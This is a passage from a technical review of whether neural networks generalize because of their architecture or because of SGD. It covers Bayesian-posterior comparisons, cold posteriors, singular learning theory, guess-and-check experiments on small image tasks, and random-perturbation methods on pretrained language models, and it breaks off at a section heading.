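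The reason a large margin could help appears in Bernstein (2022), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*. In a ReLU network with L layers and no added constants, multiplying every weight by σ multiplies the output by σ^L. Suppose the prior has weight scale σ and the outputs on the training examples must equal the labels, −1 or 1, times a number γ. In the Gaussian-process limit, the output for a new input x, divided by γ, then follows

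f(x)/γ ~ Normal( m(x), (σ^L/γ)² · v(x) )

Here m(x) and v(x) are the posterior mean and variance when σ and γ both equal one. As γ/σ^L grows, the variance shrinks to zero. Almost every network that fits the training data then gives nearly the same answer, m(x), which is also the average over all such networks.

The example with two weights behaves in the same way, with L = 1 and σ = 1. Suppose the sign of the output is the predicted class and the new input is (5, −1). When the training target is 5, a guess-and-check solution outputs 3 + (11/√5)·s, where s is a standard Gaussian. The mean is positive, but about 27% of draws are negative. When the target is 50, the mean rises to 30 and the spread stays the same, so fewer than one draw in a billion is negative. One large-margin solution is therefore as reliable as an average over many small-margin ones, which is useful as long as the average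 predicts the correct class.

Bernstein tested this on MNIST digits with two classes, using five-layer networks 2,048 units wide. Bernstein controlled the margin by training the networks to fit rescaled labels while holding the size of each weight matrix fixed. A single network with a large margin was about as accurate as the average of many networks with small margins.

This result is compatible with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found. Guess and check for classification requires only that each training output have the right sign, but their squared-error posterior required outputs close to −1 or 1, which rules out networks that only just classify the training images correctly. Their comparison may therefore understate how much SGD differs from guess and check on labels alone. They also usually stopped training at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, which left little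 time for margins to grow.

Ordinary training doesn't hold the margin at a chosen value, so a correlation between margin and accuracy could have some other cause. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) set the margin directly in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. In a standard training setup, test performance closely tracked the margin, but they also produced networks in which the two had no apparent relationship.

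## Is stochastic gradient descent a Bayesian sampler in any exact sense?

The match Mingard and colleagues measured was approximate, and their argument for it was informal. For some simple models, however, training provably samples from the posterior, and the proof shows which conditions real networks don't meet.

### Randomness from the starting point

The model with two weights is one such case, because gradient descent changes the weights only along (1, 2). A run that starts at (2, 0) ends at (2.6, 1.2), and its prediction for the input (2, −1) is 4 both before and after training.

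The argument works for any model that is linear in its weights and has fewer training examples than weights. The model's output is φ(x)·w, where φ(x) is a fixed list of features. The rows of the matrix Φ are the features of the training inputs, the vector y contains the targets, and the starting weights w0 are drawn from a standard Gaussian. The gradient of the squared error is a combination of the rows of Φ, so training never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to those rows. The rest of w is the same after every run, because the equation Φw = y determines it.

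Conditioning the Gaussian on Φw = y fixes the part of w in the row space of Φ at the same value as training does. It leaves the perpendicular part with its prior distribution, because perpendicular components of a standard Gaussian are independent. Training and conditioning therefore give the same distribution over weights.

Statisticians call this method sample-then-optimize. It also covers targets with Gaussian noise of variance σ². One adds a fresh draw of noise, e, to the targets and minimizes

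‖Φw − (y + e)‖²/σ² + ‖w − w0‖²

The minimizer is an exact posterior draw, and the method does not rely on minibatch noise. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces the method to Papandreou and Yuille (2010), while *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) credits the version for Bayesian linear models to Matthews and colleagues (2017).

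The proof fails if the starting weights have unequal standard deviations. Suppose w2 starts with a standard deviation of 2 and w1 with 1. Gradient descent still moves along (1, 2), so its predictions for (2, −1) have mean 0 and variance 8. The posterior is centred on about (0.29, 2.35), because w2 was less certain beforehand and so accounts for more of the target. The posterior predictions for (2, −1) have mean −1.76 and variance 5.88.

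### Wide networks

The same mismatch arises in very wide networks. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) studies gradient descent with squared error and a small step size in the infinite-width limit. If only the last layer trains, the earlier layers supply fixed random features, so the model is linear in its trainable weights and the trained network is an exact draw from the Gaussian-process posterior.

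If all layers train, the network still acts like a linear model, because each weight barely moves (the lazy regime). But two different functions of a pair of inputs now matter. K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs of a random network at x and x′. Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. If X is the set of training inputs and f0 the network's function before training, the trained network computes

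f(x) = f0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)^(−1) (y − f0(X))

Replacing Θ with K in this formula gives a draw from the posterior. The two distributions agree if Θ is a multiple of K, which happens when the activation function is the identity and the network has no bias terms. Lee and colleagues concluded that in other cases gradient descent doesn't sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

The formula also shows that the trained networks' predictions vary at least as much as the posterior's, because the coefficients built from K minimize the variance. In the example with unequal spreads, the variance was 8 for the trained networks and 5.88 for the posterior. The effect on test error can still be small, as it was when Mingard and colleagues compared trained networks with the posterior on MNIST.

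### Noise from minibatches

Another possible source of randomness is the noise in SGD itself. With a constant learning rate, SGD approaches a minimum of the loss and then keeps bouncing around it. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, asked when the distribution of this bouncing matches a posterior. They approximated SGD by a stochastic differential equation:

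dθ = −ε g(θ) dt + (ε/√S) B dW

Here ε is the learning rate, S the batch size, g the gradient on the full training set, and W Brownian motion. The matrix BBᵀ is the covariance of the gradient noise from a single example. Suppose that the minimum is at θ = 0 and that the loss nearby is ½θᵀAθ. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) BBᵀ

With N training examples, the posterior near the minimum has covariance A^(−1)/N. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, so that BBᵀ = c·I, SGD's covariance matches the posterior's when ε = 2S/(Nc). If the noise is uneven, a single learning rate generally can't make them equal. Mandt and colleagues derived the best single learning rate for this case, and showed that multiplying each step by a suitable multiple of the inverse noise covariance makes the sampling exact. That matrix is too large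 to use in a big network.

The theory's predictions closely matched SGD on linear regression. But the theory assumes that the noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance, that steps are small, and that the loss curves upward in every direction. A network with more weights than examples violates the last assumption, because the data leave many directions undetermined. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites evidence that the assumptions about noise and curvature often fail in two large image networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The theory also describes only movement around one minimum, so it doesn't predict which minimum SGD will reach.

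In the two-weight case, a single training example produces no minibatch noise. Suppose there are two examples, both with input (1, 2) but with targets 4 and 6. SGD never settles, but every gradient is still a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights jitter across the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5 and never move along it. Adding the Gaussian prior to the loss, as a penalty on large weights, makes the mismatch with the posterior worse. The penalty shrinks the component along the line to zero and no noise moves it away again, whereas in the posterior that component has a variance of 1.

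Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, analysed uneven noise in general. They assumed that SGD has a unique steady distribution and wrote it as

ρ(θ) ∝ exp(−Φ(θ)/τ), with τ = (learning rate)/(2 · batch size)

where Φ is now a function of the weights. Φ equals the training loss only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every setting of the weights. Otherwise SGD samples as if it had a different loss, and its most likely weights need not be minima of the real one. Under a further assumption about the forces involved, the weights also tend to circulate in loops instead of diffusing randomly. Chaudhari and Soatto found slow periodic movement of this kind in a small network that they trained for 100,000 epochs.

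They measured the noise in three networks and found that the rank of its covariance was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so nearly all directions in weight space received almost no noise. Some of this is unavoidable, since N examples can produce noise in at most N − 1 independent directions. For the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, with 50,000 images and 1.65 million weights, that limit is about 3% of the number of weights. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise vanishes and SGD stops.

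Adding equal noise in every direction by hand solves this problem and gives stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the equivalence between SGLD's long-run distribution and a Bayesian posterior, but this equivalence holds only in the limit of infinite training time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that running the dynamics forever and then removing the noise can give a different result from removing the noise first, as ordinary gradient descent does. Its posterior-based theory agreed with networks trained by Adam partly because the training procedure discarded runs stuck at poor minima.

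Researchers still use the simpler picture. For example, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD as a sampler at a temperature set by the learning rate, batch size and number of examples. It assumes small steps, small batches and a slowly changing noise covariance.

### Cold posteriors

A more direct approach is to sample the posterior of a realistic network and compare it with SGD. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, did this with a Langevin method for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDb film reviews. They averaged the predictions of the sampled networks, which is the standard Bayesian way to predict, and varied a temperature T:

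p_T(θ | data) ∝ [p(data | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has T below 1, which is equivalent to counting every example 1/T times and narrowing the prior. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable settings of the weights. In the example with two weights and one training example, cooling shrinks the variance of the prediction for (2, −1) from 5 to 5T. At zero temperature, only the weights (1, 2) remain, and gradient descent also ends there if it starts from zero.

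On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior did worse than a single network trained with SGD, which reached 92.22% accuracy. Temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better results, and on IMDb the best temperatures were about 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. The effect would be a serious problem for the pure architecture position if the posterior they sampled were the right one to compare with SGD.

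They tested several explanations for the effect. Their sampler agreed with a more exact method on small synthetic problems, where T = 1 was best, as it should be when the model's assumptions hold. Neither changing the batch size nor extrapolating to an infinite number of sampled networks removed the effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a network drawn from their standard Gaussian prior tended to assign nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, but changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect. They also ran SGD to convergence, switched to posterior sampling for 500 epochs and then switched back. SGD recovered its original accuracy, so sampling had not destroyed whatever advantage the starting point gave.

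*How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, objected that the poor results might come from the approximate sampler rather than the posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) therefore used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior density, corrects for errors in the simulation, and samples the true posterior if run long enough. They collected 720 samples for CIFAR-10 on 512 specialized processors, using more computation than 60 million epochs of SGD.

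With this sampler, the average over the ordinary posterior (T = 1) was more accurate than both a single SGD network and an average of 50 SGD networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDb. On IMDb, T = 1 was also the most accurate temperature tested. Izmailov and colleagues then reran the earlier study's code and found that the cold posterior effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. Augmentation gives the network more evidence than the posterior formula accounts for, and a lower temperature partly corrects for this mismatch.

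Augmentation can't explain the original result on IMDb, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues changed both the sampler and the prior's variance on that task, so either could be responsible. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) describes a study in which the effect persisted even with a more principled treatment of augmentation. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites other explanations, including the prior, underfitting and dataset curation. For example, if curators have removed ambiguous images, the labels are more reliable than the model assumes, so giving them extra weight is reasonable. The effect is still under study in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026).

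These comparisons are between an average over many posterior draws and one SGD network, which complicates using them to decide between architecture and optimizer. Averaging removes variance, so a good average doesn't show that a single draw is as good as an SGD solution, and guess and check returns only a single draw.

A fairer test compares the Monte Carlo average with an average over separately trained networks. If SGD sampled the posterior, the two would make the same predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions differed. The Monte Carlo average also lost more accuracy on corrupted images than the SGD networks did, and at high levels of corruption even a single SGD network was more accurate. So although both methods generalized well on ordinary test images, SGD was not an exact sampler from the posterior used in the study.

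### Loss against degeneracy

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes what the posterior itself prefers when there is a lot of data. A model is singular, very roughly, if different weights can give the same function, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes that virtually every neural network architecture qualifies. Near a solution of such a model, some changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The theory measures this degeneracy by the volume V(δ) of nearby weights whose loss is within δ of the minimum. For small δ,

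V(δ) ∝ δ^λ, ignoring logarithmic factors

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more of the surrounding weights fit almost equally well. A non-degenerate solution with d weights has λ = d/2. In the example with two weights, the squared error is below δ in a strip whose width is proportional to √δ, so λ is 1/2 instead of the non-degenerate value of 1. Every point on the line has the same λ, so degeneracy gives no reason to prefer one point over another.

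With n training examples, the posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n + c

L is the lowest average training loss in the region, and c collects smaller terms. The second term appears because only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much probability, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). With little data, the posterior can therefore concentrate on a highly degenerate solution that fits less well. As n grows, the loss matters more, and the posterior can shift abruptly to another region. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ has more probability. This resembles the volume hypothesis, but the formula is an approximation for large n, and large networks often have more weights than training examples.

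Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked this out for a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Its solutions place the features at the corners of regular polygons. A pentagon, which drops one feature, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687, while a hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. With 100 examples, the hexagon's better fit lowers the free energy by at most about 2, while its extra complexity raises it by 1.5·log 100, or about 7. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by at least 100 and the complexity raises it by about 14. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon somewhere between these sample sizes, and they confirmed by sampling that the main predicted transition occurs.

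SGD showed a similar pattern over time. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ jumped with each drop. Chen and colleagues proposed that each transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition. This is a hypothesis, because the posterior changes as the amount of data grows, whereas SGD moves through its stages on a fixed task as the number of steps grows. They also point to a large literature on deep linear networks, where gradient descent moves from simple solutions to complex ones for reasons derivable from the training dynamics alone.

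The free-energy formula is a result about the posterior, and *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer degenerate solutions, although it mentions one family of models in which gradient noise has been proved to lead to them. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction, whereas a Bayesian learner would not.

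According to *From Global to Local* (2025), researchers now estimate λ in language models with up to 100 million weights by running SGLD near a solution that ordinary training has already found. These estimates describe the region around that solution and can't show whether the posterior would have favored it over distant alternatives.

### How far SGD follows the posterior

*Almost Bayesian*, by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, tries to connect SGD to Bayesian sampling by treating SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are harder to reach than others. Under ordinary Langevin noise, the distance the weights move grows as the square root of time, an exponent of 0.5. They found slower growth late in training, with exponents between 0.32 and 0.49 in three small language models and 0.004 or less in three image networks. At an exponent of 0.004, doubling the training time increases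 the distance by only about 0.3%, so SGD is very unlikely to reach all the weights that the posterior covers in these image networks.

Their theory accordingly concerns a local steady state. Within a region where the diffusion rate D is roughly constant, it predicts

p(w | data) ∝ ρ(w) · p_SGD(w)^(m·D)

where ρ is the prior and m the number of examples. Raising SGD's distribution to a power corrects for how easily training can reach each solution.

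To test this, they trained many identical networks on a simple synthetic dataset, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often each method landed in each cluster. SGD put more probability on one cluster than the posterior did. After the correction, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was only 0.009. However, D depends on a length scale that they chose by how well the theory fitted SGD's observed distribution, and the posterior was itself an SGLD approximation. The result therefore supports a corrected version of the Bayesian picture on one small problem, but the need for a correction is evidence against the exact version.

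## What happens when random guessing replaces gradient descent?

Most of the comparisons so far relied on infinitely wide networks or on samplers that follow gradients. A more direct test of the architecture position is to train ordinary networks without gradients and see whether they still generalize. In an early attempt, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained one image network, VGG13, with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. Every version did far better on test images than a linear model that fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly but scored only 49% on the test set. They concluded that the preference for good solutions comes in large part from the shape of the loss function, not from the choice of optimizer alone. However, all these methods improve the weights step by step, so they may share a bias that random guessing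 lacks.

Huang and colleagues showed that bad solutions exist by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the network for misclassifying an extra set of images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, ordinary training produced a network with 97.1% test accuracy, while the altered loss produced one with 28.2%. Both networks fit the training set perfectly and had the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights.

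They proposed that ordinary training avoids the bad solutions because those solutions take up very little room. To measure this, they estimated the volume of each solution's basin, the surrounding region of low loss. They recorded how far the weights could move in each of 3,000 random directions before the loss passed a cutoff. If r(u) is that distance in direction u and the network has n weights, the volume is

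V = ω_n · E[r(u)^n]

where ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius one. The exponent turns small differences in width into enormous differences in volume. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of one they trained on CIFAR-10, a basin that is 10% wider in every direction has about 10^11,000 times the volume. On SVHN, the basins of good solutions were larger than those of bad ones by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude.

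These figures compare individual basins around solutions that training had already found. The total volume of bad solutions also depends on the number of bad basins, which could be enormous too. Huang and colleagues also left open how to define volume so that rescaling the weights doesn't change it. Random guessing avoids the need to count basins because it samples from all of them in proportion to their volume.

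### Guess and check on a handful of images

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on real images and proposed the volume hypothesis to explain the results. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to tell apart two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using between 2 and 32 training images. They drew every weight uniformly from [−1, 1]. LeNet can fit all the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the guessed networks did much better than linear models, and Chiang and colleagues judged their test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

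Guessing was too slow for larger training sets and more classes, so the study used two other gradient-free methods for those cases. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes near the best network found so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD. In slides on the study, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledged that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods build on their earlier steps, so the result depends on the path they take as well as on volume.

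The example with two weights shows that a search without gradients can have its own bias. Suppose a search starts at (0, 0) and repeatedly makes a small change to whichever single weight lowers the loss most. It will always change w2, because w2 has twice the effect on the output, and will stop at (0, 2.5). Its prediction for the input (2, −1) is then −2.5, whereas gradient descent predicts 0 and the predictions from guess and check are spread around 0.

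### Why the loss bins matter

Chiang and colleagues' finding that guess and check matches SGD depends on sorting the networks into bins by training loss and comparing test accuracy within each bin, instead of comparing each method's overall average.

The raw loss is not suitable for this in a ReLU network. Let g(x) be the difference between the network's two outputs for image x, and let the label y be −1 or 1. The loss for that image is

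log(1 + e^(−y·g(x)))

If we ignore bias terms, rescaling a layer's weights changes the size of g(x) but not the predicted class. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up the weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided out the size of each layer's weights before computing the loss, so that a low normalized loss roughly indicates a large margin.

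Within a loss bin, networks found by guess and check were about as accurate as those found by SGD. But networks in the lower-loss bins were more accurate, and guessing mostly produced networks with higher losses. Chiang wrote in the slides that without the bins, SGD "would perform much much better".

To see how much this can hide, suppose that every low-loss network scores 95% and every high-loss network 80%, whichever method found it. If 90% of SGD's networks have low loss but only 10% of the guessed ones do, the averages are

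0.9 · 95% + 0.1 · 80% = 93.5% for SGD, and

0.1 · 95% + 0.9 · 80% = 81.5% for guess and check.

The binned comparison tests whether SGD has some benefit beyond reaching a low normalized loss. But reaching a low normalized loss may be SGD's contribution, in which case the comparison would show no difference. Comparing the expected test error of SGD and random guessing requires the overall averages.

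### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and reported those averages. In their main comparison, networks had to tell handwritten 0s from 7s after training on 16 images. For each way of drawing the weights, they collected 2,000 LeNet networks from SGD and 2,000 from guess and check, all with perfect training accuracy. They ran SGD for 60 epochs with a fixed learning rate and no weight decay or augmentation.

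With weights drawn from [−1, 1], as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard initialization, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's accuracy hardly changed.

Rescaling a layer changes no predicted class, so it has no effect on guess and check. It does affect SGD, because SGD's steps depend on the gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to g(x) has size 1/(1 + e^(y·g(x))), which is about 0.27 when y·g(x) is 1 and about 2 × 10^(−9) when it is 20. Standard (Kaiming) initialization usually gives the weights of a unit with n inputs a variance of 2/n, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. Drawing the weights from [−1, 1] instead makes the outputs of the full-size LeNet about a thousand times larger. With outputs this large, once SGD has classified all the training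 images correctly, its gradients are so small that it practically stops, with the decision boundary still close to some of those images. Peleg and Hein concluded that Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared guess and check with SGD stopped early.

On this task, properly initialized SGD has an error rate of 3.7%, nearly four fifths lower than the 17.2% for guess and check. But guess and check still does far better than a function chosen at random among those that fit the training data, which would have an expected error rate of 50%. Guess and check therefore achieves about 33 of SGD's 46 percentage points of improvement over chance, without any gradient descent.

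Another experiment started SGD from 500 networks that guess and check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. So networks that generalize this well make up only a small part of the volume that fits the 16 training images, and SGD moves towards them from elsewhere in that volume.

Peleg and Hein also examined SGD after one epoch from standard starting weights, when its normalized losses were similar to those of guess and check. SGD's networks were still more accurate than guessed networks in the same bin. On this task, then, SGD does better even in the binned comparison when its starting weights are reasonable.

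### Width and the choice of normalization

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guess and check improves as the network gets wider, which would mean good solutions fill a larger share of the volume in wide networks. This result again came from comparing networks within loss bins, and Peleg and Hein found that a different normalization reverses it.

The original normalization divides g(x) by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a layer's weight matrix. However, a layer's effect on the margin depends on how much it can stretch a signal, and its maximum stretch is the matrix's spectral norm. In an m by m matrix of independent random entries, the Frobenius norm is about √m/2 times the spectral norm. Making the layer four times as wide doubles that ratio, so the normalization penalizes wide networks more. A wide network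 therefore needs a larger margin to end up in the same bin as a narrow one, which could explain why the wide network is also more accurate.

Peleg and Hein instead divided g(x) by its steepest slope at any training or test image. This estimates the minimum distance from an image to the decision boundary, since an output of 6 with a slope of at most 2 can't fall to zero within a distance of 3. Among guess-and-check networks with similar values of the resulting loss, wider ones were slightly less accurate, because margins grew slightly with width while overall accuracy stayed the same.

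Because the two normalizations lead to opposite conclusions, Peleg and Hein based their main findings on average test accuracy, which needs no normalization. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST versions of LeNet had between 269 and 43,746 weights, and even the smallest could fit any labelling of the training images.

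SGD improved with width in every case. Guess and check stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. Width also didn't change a random network's chance of fitting the training data. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found larger margins in wider networks. The extra weights did not make the guessed networks overfit, although Neyshabur and colleagues had conjectured that most solutions in a large network would overfit horribly.

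The researchers also trained the narrowest network on 400 images. It then generalized well, so good weight settings exist even at that width, but SGD doesn't find them from a few images. The researchers ask whether a different optimizer could.

### Depth

Depth had the opposite effect. Peleg and Hein started with a narrow five-layer LeNet and repeatedly removed the largest layer until two were left. Guess and check was consistently worse in the deeper networks. SGD could make up for the added depth on easy pairs such as 0 and 7, but on harder pairs such as 3 and 5 it also got worse.

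Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the training images, which suggests that they tend to compute more complex functions. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture because it occurs with both methods. Removing layers also cut the number of weights, from 4,753 to 198 on MNIST, but the width experiments suggest that the number of weights by itself has little effect on guess and check.

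They don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks do very well with enough data, and the researchers speculate that the same would be true of guess and check. Alexander and colleagues have since analyzed guess and check mathematically in wide and deep models, using matrix factorization as a simpler stand-in for neural networks.

### Why guessing stops at a few dozen images

Guess and check needs 1/P(S) guesses on average, where P(S) is the chance that one random network fits the training set. With coin-toss labels, that would be 2^n guesses for n images. A random network can beat the coin because its answers on different images are related, so one that fits the first k images is more likely than not to get the next one right. On average, that likelihood is the test accuracy of guess and check after k training images. Calling it a_k gives, roughly,

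P(S) ≈ a_0 · a_1 · … · a_(n−1)

At an accuracy of 82.8%, each additional image multiplies the expected number of guesses by 1/0.828, or about 1.21, so 12 more images make the search roughly ten times longer. Better generalization slows this growth, but the growth remains exponential unless accuracy keeps getting closer to 100%. If accuracy were 99% throughout, fitting 10,000 images would still take about 10^44 guesses.

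Randomly guessing a network that fits the first few training images can be harder than guessing the same number of coin tosses. Peleg and Hein note that random networks often give every image the same label, and such a network can't fit a training set that contains both classes.

Random guessing takes even more guesses when there are more classes. With ten classes, fitting 30 images by chance would take about 10^30 guesses, so Pakman and colleagues used a different sampling method to study ten-class training sets of up to 600 images. They found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

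### Random search around a trained language model

Gradient-free methods have recently worked on much larger networks, but only on language models already pretrained on large amounts of text. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to adjust all the weights of models with billions of parameters, and got better results than established reinforcement learning methods.

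Evolution strategies use random numbers, but they are not guess and check. At each step, the method adds N random perturbations ε_n to the current weights, gives each perturbed model a score, and normalizes the scores to r̂_n. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the update as

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + α · (1/N) · Σ_n r̂_n · ε_n

where α is the step size. Perturbations that score well pull the weights towards themselves, so the average step approximates the gradient of the score. In the example with two weights, using the negative squared error as the score, the average step from (0, 0) is a multiple of (1, 2). With a very large N and small steps, the method would end close to (1, 2), as gradient descent does.

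Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used a method much closer to guessing, called RandOpt. They made up to 5,000 versions of a pretrained model by adding Gaussian noise to its weights, scored each version on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to each new question by vote. RandOpt mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation. However, the reinforcement learning models answered each question only once, without a vote, and some of RandOpt's gains came from better formatting of answers. Gan and Isola also found that the share of random perturbations that improve a model's score by a given amount rose steadily with model size.

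The volume hypothesis is about weights drawn without any knowledge of the data. RandOpt draws from a small region around weights that gradient descent has already found. Its guesses therefore depend on whatever led training to those weights, so its success is compatible with either position on where the inductive bias comes from. In the two-weight example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) fit the training example equally well, but for the input (2, −1), small perturbations of (1, 2) all give predictions near 0, while small perturbations of (3, 1) give predictions near 5. RandOpt also keeps the highest scorers and combines their answers, whereas guess and check returns the first network that fits.

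In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola found that random guessing worked only after pretraining. They tried 1,000 random perturbations of a network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, the perturbations barely changed the network's predictions, and none came close to the target curve. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, some perturbed networks continued the target curve well. Gan and Isola describe untrained networks as being in a "needle in a haystack" regime, where finding a solution requires a structured search. Pretraining is also much harder without gradients. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that gradient-free pretraining requires a large population of perturbations, although a single perturbation per update can be enough for fine-tuning.

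RandOpt's gains may not depend on the volume of good weights near the pretrained model. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. Each copy of the model instead had a fixed random number added to each possible next token's score, so that it favored some words over others. Selection and voting worked as before. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of weight perturbations. On strong models, ordinary random sampling with a majority vote did about as well as perturbing the weights. The gains can therefore come from varied outputs, selection and voting alone, although Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that good weights are common near a pretrained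 model.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suggest why such crude changes are enough. They froze the model's weights and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the internal signals regardless of the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains roughly 200 times as many values. They conclude that the pretrained model already has most of the ability these tasks need, and that the random perturbations Gan and Isola found useful bring out existing abilities. Learning arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, which a model can learn only from the new data, depended more on changes that vary with the input. When they replaced LoRA's changes with their average over all inputs, the models kept 74% of the gain on such rules, compared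 with 92% on rules the model could already follow, such as returning the last word of the input.

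## Does the answer change as the training set grows?

In the example with two weights, a second training example can remove the optimizer's influence. If its input is (2, −1) and its target is 5, only the weights (3, 1) fit both examples, so gradient descent and guess and check return the same function. Large networks usually have more weights than examples and don't reach this point, but each new example still rules out some of the functions that fit the earlier ones. The optimizer may therefore matter less as the training set grows. Guess and check can't test this, because it becomes too slow after a few dozen images.

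### Measuring volumes too small to hit by guessing

Physicists have a similar problem. The atoms in a magnet can point up or down in an enormous number of arrangements, and only a tiny fraction of these have very low energy. Physicists call the number of arrangements at each energy the density of states. *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (Wang and Landau, 2001) introduced a way to estimate it without relying on finding the rare arrangements by chance.

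For a neural network, the training accuracy A and the test accuracy Q take the place of energy. The density of states g(A, Q) is the number of weight settings that give those two accuracies. Pakman and colleagues used networks in which each weight is either −1 or 1, so the number of settings is finite. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 settings, or about 10^22,866.

The algorithm starts from random weights, with every g(A, Q) set to 1 and a factor f set to e (about 2.718). It then repeats these steps:

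1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current pair of accuracies by f, and add one to the count of visits to that pair.
4. Once every pair has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, reset the counts and replace f with its square root.
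5. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Each visit to a pair of accuracies raises the estimate of g, the number of weight settings with that pair, and makes the walk less likely to return there. If the estimates were exact, the walk would visit each setting with probability proportional to 1/g. All pairs would then get the same number of visits, so an even spread of visits suggests that the estimates are right. Suppose three pairs contain 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 settings. Random guessing finds the rarest pair about once in a million draws, while the walk, with accurate estimates, spends about a third of its time there.

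The method gives only relative sizes, but that is enough to find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data. Wang and Landau checked it on a 32 × 32 grid of magnetic spins, where the exact answer is known, and the average error in log g was 0.035%. In *Density of states in neural networks* (2024), Mele, Menichetti and colleagues had already applied the method to binary networks, but they counted settings by training loss alone, which gives no information about generalization.

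### Typical networks that beat trained ones

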